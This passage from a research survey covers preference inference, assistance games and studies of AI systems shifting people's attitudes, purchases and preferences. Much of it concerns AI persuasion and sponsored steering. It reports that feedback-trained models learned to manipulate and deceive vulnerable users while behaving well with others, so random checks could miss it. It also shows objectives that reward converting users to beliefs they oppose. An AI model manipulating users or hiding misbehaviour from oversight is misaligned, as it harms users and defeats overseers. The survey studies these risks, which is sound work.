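They call the pull a prior over actions, and it could represent a default. If the preselected brand A has a pull of 0.8 and B has 0.2, and a preference multiplies the odds by four as before, someone who prefers A takes A 94% of the time and someone who prefers B takes A 50% of the time. In five typical weeks, the woman with no preference picks A four times and B once. The original assistant would then assign a 98.5% probability to her preferring A, while an assistant that accounts for the default would assign about 60%. Choosing against a default is strong evidence of a preference, so her one choice of B almost cancels the four choices of A.

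The original assistant does even worse if it preselects whichever brand it thinks she prefers. It starts at even odds, so it picks the first default at random. The brand she takes that week becomes its best guess and so the next default, and she takes the default 80% of the time. It has a one in four chance of ever returning to even odds, and if it does, the process starts again. Eventually it becomes almost certain that she prefers one brand, and most of its evidence comes from its own defaults.

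*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a similar loop in advertising. A system shows people manipulative adverts, they buy the products, and the system naively infers that they really like the products.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

The grocery assistant could learn how defaults affect the woman by switching them at random. It could then predict her choices better, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect predictions would not reveal what she wants.

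A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. This is like being told the product of two numbers and asked for one of them. A theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner leads from one to the other. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

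Suppose the woman always takes the preselected brand. At least three explanations fit:

- She has no goal here, and simply takes what is preselected.
- She wants whatever is preselected, and is good at getting it.
- She wants to avoid whatever is preselected, and is so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. For each of the three explanations, this program is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's real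 goal from its exact opposite.

They argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to account for why anchors seem to affect prices more for chocolate than for wine. They make this argument informally and present it as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

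Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the observer knows exactly how people choose. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", an adjustment that makes some situations look more rewarding and others less without changing which actions are best. A program that picks the wrong version will still act correctly in the same environment, while one that confuses a goal with a bias may pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

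Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about someone who learns by trial and error. She repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds at a fixed rate, and an observer sees only her picks. Suppose she fails to notice half of all successes, so an option that works 80% of the time seems to her to work only 40% of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options worked half as often. No amount of watching will change the observer's odds between these two explanations.

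People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which people didn't learn from observation alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline, because we assume that people generally want to finish what they work hard on, and often underestimate how long it will take.

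Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help an observer infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either goal would lead her to call. An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has, but would still have to assume what each step represents.

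### When there is no goal to recover

These methods are designed to find a goal that already exists, which is a further problem when people construct their preferences as they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call the combination of an empty reward function and a planner that ignores it "degenerate", because it fits the behaviour without being a reasonable account of it. But this combination is close to the truth for the woman with the tomatoes, so an assumption strong enough to rule it out would lead the assistant to attribute to her a preference that she doesn't have.

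An assistant can instead treat the lack of a preference as a hypothesis. Suppose it starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the user prefers A, she prefers B, or she has no preference and takes the default 80% of the time. It assumes that people with a preference choose their favourite 80% of the time, whatever the default. If she takes a preselected A three times, "prefers A" and "no preference" are each just under 50% likely. If the assistant then preselects B for three weeks and she takes B each time, the probability of "no preference" rises to 97%.

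So six choices can be enough if the assistant varies the default. But the result depends on the assistant's assumption that people with a preference don't follow defaults. Someone who likes A slightly better but doesn't bother to change the default would look as if she had no preference.

Someone with "no preference" may be indifferent between the options or may not have ranked them yet. Philosophers distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two job offers, an extra $100 a year should decide the matter. If she hasn't worked out how to weigh an interesting job against a secure one, the $100 probably won't help.

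Her preference may also form while the assistant is watching. After a few weeks, the woman may start to think of A as her usual brand and miss it when the shop runs out. The assistant's belief that she prefers A would then be correct, though it was false at first and the default helped make it true. Bayes' rule with a fixed goal can't represent this change, because it treats the first choice and the tenth as evidence about the same goal.

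### Inferring biases along with goals

Programs can try to learn a person's biases instead of assuming she has none. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents looked only a few steps ahead or gave in to small rewards nearby, while others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how the agents planned and then inferred their goals.

To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. That assumption alone can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal perfectly from someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. So they also assume either that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants or that the program is given the agent's goals for some of the tasks.

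Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network only approximated planning, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption of consistent planning is doubtful for people, who may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Preference reversals are a clear example, because people may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, even though choosing and pricing look like very similar tasks.

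De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers a person's goals and biases while giving advice. It suggests an action, observes whether the person takes it, and updates its estimates of those goals and biases. They tested it in simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, where it did better than assistants that first learned the goal and then took over the decisions, and better than a version that ignored biases.

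Their model of how people respond to advice partly accounts for the influence of a suggestion. The person first picks an option herself, then compares it with the suggested one and switches with a probability that depends on how much better the suggestion is. If she values two options equally, she picks the suggested one half the time and switches to it in half of the remaining cases, so she ends up with it 75% of the time. The assistant would not treat this as evidence that she likes it more. But the assistant needs a model of the person in advance, including the kinds of bias she might have, and it assumes that the way she responds to advice doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same point about several earlier methods, which all assume that people's behaviour doesn't change as they learn.

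Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which people's mistakes come from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. A program could then predict likely errors without a complete list of biases, and the assumption gives a reason to reject the idea that someone is trying to fail. The program would also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This seems reasonable for a chess move, but less so for an unsettled trade-off, since the people in the kidney study who took longer tended to make less stable choices.

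An observer can learn things by intervening that it cannot learn by watching. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who discounts the failures of an option she already believes in. The observer makes that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it, so her next choice shows which she is. Their guarantee that this test works applies only when she is already very confident in the option. The test also doesn't detect the bias of the woman who misses half of all successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone. And it assumes that each option has a true success rate. A person who is still forming a preference has no such rate to misjudge, and a run of arranged failures might simply put her off the option.

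### Assistance games with incomplete preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow the human in an assistance game to be unable to rank some pairs of options. She has several utility functions and ranks one option above another only if it is better on all of them. When she has to choose between options she can't rank, she uses a weighted average of these functions, with weights that vary somewhat between occasions.

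Suppose she judges hiking boots by safety and comfort. Her weight on safety averages 0.6 and typically varies by about 0.1.

| Comparison | Better boot (safety, comfort) | Other boot (safety, comfort) | Average advantage | How often she picks the better boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a trade-off | 8, 4 | 4, 8 | 0.8 | 84% |
| Without a trade-off | 4.8, 4.8 | 4, 4 | 0.8 | 100% |

A program that assumes a single utility function and constant random error can't fit both rows. It will infer that she makes mistakes, even though her judgments of safety and comfort never change.

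This affects whether the robot accepts supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can let it proceed or switch it off. If the robot is certain what she wants and thinks she makes mistakes, it never defers, because asking her could only introduce errors. If she is instead rational and can say that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives.

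Benavoli and colleagues therefore call the usual practice of forcing raters to choose "flawed from the start". Letting raters decline to choose only partly solves the problem if developers then discard those responses, as Christiano and colleagues did.

The model still assumes that the separate utility functions exist beforehand and don't change. This fits someone who knows what she values but hasn't settled the trade-offs, though not the students in the job-offer experiments, whose liking for the features themselves shifted. And when neither option is better on every count, the robot has no basis for choosing between them. It can recognise that the person has no ranking, but the model includes no method for helping her form one.

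### Assistance games with changing preferences

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the human's preference stays the same. Their game has many rounds, each with its own preference parameter θ, which only the human sees. In each round, the human acts first and the assistant responds.

They give learning methods for both players and compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. In the long run, the players are guaranteed about 63% of that reward (1 − 1/e). Most computer scientists believe a conjecture that implies no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The players may fall short of the 63% while they learn, but the limit on their total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Ignoring small factors, when the number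 of rounds is 16 times as large, the limit is about 8 times as large, or 4 times if the players agree on a code beforehand.

These guarantees cover changing preferences but not constructed ones, because the human still has to know her preference in every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. This assumption fails if the woman comes to like brand A because the assistant kept preselecting it. They prove fundamental limits on learning when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds. The assistant may also have an incentive to influence those preferences, depending on its objective.

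Another assumption is that the assistant sees the reward after each round. In practice the reward would have to be something like a rating, and people's ratings of AI replies are often inconsistent.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead change how people answer to fit the program's assumptions. They focus on two rules a program might assume people follow when comparing clips of behaviour. Under the partial return rule, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the regret rule, they prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under the partial return rule, but under the regret rule, buying the ticket was a mistake either way.

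Participants first learned to play a driving game, including how many points everything in it was worth. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to influence their answers in three ways, each time with a control group:

- They displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen.
- They taught people to calculate one of these figures and had them practise with feedback.
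- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

They also repeated the training experiment with people who learned a rule in the driving game and then applied it to a new game about a spaceship.

| Intervention | People per influenced group | Answers fitted partial return better? | Answers fitted regret better? |
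|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 and 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training didn't carry over to the new game because calculating regret tired people out. In another version of the driving game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, neither of two new questions significantly moved answers towards its intended rule, and one significantly moved them towards the other rule. Small changes in wording can therefore have effects the designers didn't plan.

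In most cases, programs that learned from the influenced answers played nearly perfectly more often than programs that learned from the control group's answers. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made the program do worse even though people followed the rule closely. The groups were small in all but the first experiment. The significance tests also treated each comparison, rather than each person, as a separate data point, so they may overstate how well the results generalise to other raters.

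Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, for example by teaching them to compare routes by regret, without changing the underlying reward function. This fairly describes their experiments, because everyone had learned the point values beforehand. There was therefore a correct reward function, and the researchers could check how well a program recovered it.

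The new questions are harder to classify. Someone can correctly answer that one path reflects better decision-making and still prefer the other. Her answer may be useful as a judgment about decisions, but a program shouldn't record it as her preference. Similarly, a company can legitimately train raters to apply a written safety policy, but their ratings then show how the policy applies to each reply, not what the raters would like from a chatbot.

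Training raters is most likely to shape their preferences when they are judging something they haven't settled. For example, they aren't given point values for warmth and accuracy in a reply to a grieving user. If a rater has no view on how to trade these off, a lesson on comparing replies may give her one. Her answers will become more consistent and the reward model will predict them better, but both would also happen if the training had only helped her express a view she already held.

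Developers could test which of these is happening by randomly splitting raters into two groups, teaching one to judge by partial return and the other by regret, and inferring a reward function from each group's answers with the matching rule. If the two reward functions agree, the training probably helped measure something the raters already shared. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at least one kind of training probably shaped the preferences, or the raters didn't follow the rule they learned. Giving the same training to people who have learned a known set of point values would help separate these explanations.

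## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

An AI assistant that tells the first-time boot buyer about deep treads could change her beliefs, her attitude, her choice or her lasting preferences. Her beliefs change if she comes to think that deep treads grip better in mud, her attitude if she feels more favourable towards them, and her choice if she buys a pair with deep treads. If she still looks for deep treads two years later, in a shop with no assistant, that would be evidence of a lasting preference.

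One of these can change without the others. If she always wanted to avoid slipping, her new belief is enough to explain the purchase without any change in what she wants. Researchers have measured beliefs, attitudes and choices much more often than lasting preferences, and they have usually taken their measurements soon after the interaction.

### Writing assistants that favour one opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had set up to generate arguments that social media is either good or bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word or ignore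 it.

People who wrote with a model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side its suggestions supported. When Jakesch and colleagues then surveyed attitudes, 45% of those who had written with the model favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each model shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, a third of the effect of wording in the large replication of the disease problem.

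Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, because people who finished quickly followed the model more. But on average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the model's side. Most didn't notice the slant, and when the suggestions opposed their own views, only 30% called them unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues discuss self-perception as one explanation, in which people without a firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written a paragraph praising social media may conclude that she likes it. The researchers chose this topic because few people have entrenched views on it, so many participants may have constructed an attitude as they wrote. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody stated an opinion beforehand. The researchers asked participants afterwards what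 they had thought before the task, and even these recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the model, so asking users is a poor way to learn whether an assistant has changed their minds.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), on which many people presumably already have a view. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did.

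That last comparison suggests that taking part in the writing matters, as well as the arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Suggestions interrupt people as they come up with ideas, and they start judging whether they agree with the model instead of thinking of their own points. Query theory would predict that this affects attitudes, since the model's reasons come first. But the advantage of coming first is short-lived, and both attitude experiments relied on a survey after the writing task, so the writers might have thought differently a week later.

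### Open and covert political argument

AI systems that argue openly have larger immediate effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

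The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

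This suggests that the AI changed attitudes largely by changing beliefs. Someone who turns against a housing policy because she now thinks it will raise rents may still want what she wanted before. Experiments on conspiracy theories, which measure belief directly, also suggest that information matters. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points when the AI offered facts without being told to persuade, and by 9 points when people knew it would try to persuade them. The effect was clearly weaker when the AI had to argue without evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI can also increase such beliefs, but that later corrections reverse the increase.

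Covert argument by a chatbot changed people's views far less than open persuasion in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

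The gap doesn't necessarily mean that people resist hidden arguments better than open ones. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. An open conversation also leaves room for many more claims. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

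This reassurance applies less well to shopping or career advice, because someone who asks an assistant which boots to buy has raised the topic herself and wants to hear its arguments.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. More of the AI's effect remained over a shorter period in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where 36% to 42% was left after a month.

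In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, so there is no sign that the AI made people more generous beyond the first donation.

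*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those views had no comparable effect. An assistant could therefore weaken an existing attitude without replacing it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view of certain acts, the acts' average immorality rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 at the follow-up. But the sample was small. Those acts also started with much lower ratings than the control acts, which averaged 5.40, and very low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same acts again. Some of the increase might have happened without the chatbot, though probably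 not all of it.

### Steering a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a simulated bookshop with 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

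| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Labels produced only the small reduction shown in the table, which was not statistically significant. The chatbots described sponsored books enthusiastically, but the tactics that best predicted success were raising doubts about the alternatives and describing them flatly. The researchers did not vary these tactics, so the link may not be causal. If it is, the chatbots steered people partly by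 making the other options look worse, much as a decoy does.

Salvi and colleagues let people swap the book they had picked for $1, to test whether they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. People could decide again after learning which books the system had promoted. In the three groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, the share keeping their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

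Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot generated "genuine conviction", but participants may simply have had no settled preference among the books. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched a request and marked one of them as sponsored at random, so the sponsored book was on average as suitable as the other four. A reader with no settled ranking of five similar thrillers loses little if a chatbot picks one for her, and she should be about as likely to keep it as any other. The researchers did not check whether participants read the book or looked for others like it, and people in the chatbot groups did not say they were more likely to read theirs. The experiment shows that an AI can steer people toward a sponsor's product when they have no settled preference, but not that it changes what they like to read.

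An assistant might also steer people through the questions it asks. If it asks the boot buyer about grip and never about weight, it could favour the seller of heavy boots without making any claims about them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with a simulated shopping agent, but it has no evidence from people.

### Preferring to confide in an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closest to measuring a lasting preference. In two experiments, people described a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of this choice. After talking for five minutes, 70% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a human. The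 effect appeared whichever partner people had first chosen.

In a longer trial, run with OpenAI, researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on topics that varied by group. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
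|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Simply getting used to a chatbot doesn't explain these changes, because people who stuck to non-personal topics hardly changed their answers.

Some of the increase in choosing AI could come from people learning about AI rather than changing what they want. In the short experiments, people who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its emotional support afterwards as highly as people who chose the AI had expected to rate it. They may always have wanted whichever listener was most supportive. The fall in choosing a human is harder to explain this way, because learning that a chatbot listens well is no reason to think less of one's friends. It could mean that people were starting to replace human listeners with AI.

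The trial is limited evidence of a lasting change. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than half provided usable data, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it is unclear whether the new preferences lasted after the conversations stopped. Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would do and did not record whom they actually turned to.

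Other longitudinal studies report related changes. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every experimental group felt closer to an AI model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases its main finding, stated in the title, on 12 sessions over three weeks in which people used chatbots that differed in how much they flattered and agreed with them. If this result holds up, an AI could change people's preferences about each other without arguing for anything.

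### Influence learned from user feedback

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to influence people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to influence people when training rewarded it only for good feedback, such as a thumbs up. The study used reinforcement learning with simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use.

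In Williams and Carroll's study, the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users who responded well to such behavior. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Williams and Carroll also looked at further safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies during training, but caution that these remedies can look more promising than they are.

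These results concern users' feedback, which is easier to change than their preferences. A model can get a thumbs up by lying about whether it booked a flight, but the user still wants the flight. A model can also get approval by changing what the user wants, and an objective that counts only approval does not distinguish between the two methods.

More recent work with people has identified some behaviours that such training might reinforce. In the 28-day trial, Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to end up preferring AI for personal matters. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about twice the odds of this preference, after adjusting for people's initial preference. But the researchers did not vary validation experimentally, and people who were warming to the chatbot may have shared more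 feelings for it to validate.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which select the films, videos or products that people see, have influenced choices for much longer than chatbots have. In some simulations, they also appear to change tastes. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. When the users then rated 500 random films, they tended to give higher ratings to action and horror, particularly after scrolling through more than 20 pages. The simulation is useful for testing recommenders, but it can't establish that people respond in the same way, because the simulated users were language models that may have learned to associate familiarity with liking from their training text.

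Field studies, by contrast, observe many real people but don't measure their tastes directly. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, some got recommendations from a frozen version of the system, while others got all the improvements Netflix made in that time. The improved system shifted recommendations towards moderately popular titles that suited subscribers better, and those subscribers watched more. That could happen without any change in their tastes, if the system simply got better at serving them.

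People's viewing can change after an intervention has ended even if their tastes haven't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a temporary campaign that exposed users to content they might not otherwise have seen. Their viewing was different afterwards, which could look like a new habit. The paper attributes the change to the recommender, which learned from users' reactions and changed what it showed them. The effect was largest for users with moderate earlier exposure, where the system had the most to learn, and it spread across 38 categories of content instead of reinforcing old patterns. Tastes may have changed too, but viewing records alone can't establish that.

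Researchers could separate changes in what people want from changes in what they are shown by giving everyone the same unpersonalised catalogue after the experiment. If people who had used different recommenders still chose different films, the difference would come from the people rather than the films they were offered.

### What researchers have yet to measure

Most experiments on AI influence concern politics, conspiracy theories or other public issues, and few concern tastes or personal goals. *From People to Prompts* (Geoff Tomaino, 2026) describes an exception, in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They all talked with an AI that argued for the opposite of their initial position, but some thought it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no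 point in trying to persuade it. This makes everyday preferences seem at least as open to influence as political ones, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed when they exercised.

Long follow-ups are also rare, especially after repeated use. Hackenburg and colleagues waited up to ten months, but mostly to see whether the effects of brief conversations lasted. Velez and colleagues and Shi and colleagues studied weeks of use, but not the months afterward. Kirk and colleagues followed up after nearly two years, but had no comparison group without AI.

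Even a long follow-up needs a baseline, because people's preferences also drift without AI. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data that could help estimate this drift. People rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and predicted how their own ratings would change. Repeated ratings before an experiment would also help researchers tell whether an AI replaced a preference or supplied one where there was none.

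A study of boot buyers could combine these measures. Researchers would ask people several times what they want in a boot, then randomly assign each person an assistant that emphasises either grip or low weight. A year later, everyone would receive the same facts about boots and choose a pair from the same shelf, with no assistant. If the two groups still chose differently, the assistants would probably have changed what people want, since different beliefs about the boots or different options would be unlikely explanations.

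## Training objectives that reward changing the user

Depending on its training objective, an AI system may score better by giving people what they want or by changing it. The result depends especially on whether the objective counts what the user wants at the start, at each moment along the way, or at the end.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. In that case, she eats badly and is happy about it, though the prospect would have horrified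 her at the start.

### The dynamic-reward model

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The AI searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

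Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of them. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- States, written s, describe the world outside the person.
- Each θ stands for a cognitive state the person could be in.
- Actions, written a, are what the AI can do.
- A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next s and the next θ, given the current s, θ and a.
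- For each θ there is a reward function, which scores every action in every state.

The AI's actions can affect the person's reward function as well as the world. Each reward function scores even the actions the AI might take when the person holds a different one, so someone can object now to a future in which an AI has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If the boot buyer learns that deep treads grip better in mud, her reward function may change, even if all she wanted was to avoid slipping. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count changes in belief, but they doubt that methods for learning reward functions can reliably separate beliefs from preferences.

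If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to hold, the AI can follow it. Otherwise the situation is called "normatively ambiguous", and the model doesn't determine what the AI should do until someone chooses an objective.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing some would make him a believer. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes or keeps him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original view. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

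| Bob's view at the time | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the view Bob holds at that step. Converting him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, while leaving him alone scores 10 at every step. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The AI does best by converting Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, even though he starts out strongly opposed.

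A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that Bob gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes points can be added up over time, and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Perhaps the original Bob should object more strongly when the horizon is longer, so that his −100 becomes −1,000. But then the believer could raise his score too, and both could keep changing their scores indefinitely.

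Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. Suppose a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after the AI first influences her, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after this change. Leaving her alone for ten steps earns the AI 50 points, but influencing her for nine steps and then leaving her alone earns 185, because her scores are higher from the second step on.

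This is a particular problem for constructed preferences because the overall level of someone's scores is often the least settled part of their preferences, as the anchoring experiments showed for prices. An AI that maximised real-time reward could increase its reward by getting people to give ratings near the top of the scale, even if they liked nothing any better.

### What counts as an influence incentive

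Whether an AI influenced someone depends on what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person's reward function may still change under inaction, since people also change their minds without AI, and they call this development its "natural evolution". A policy influences the person if it alters the probabilities of the different paths her reward function could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an "influence incentive" if every optimal policy influences her.

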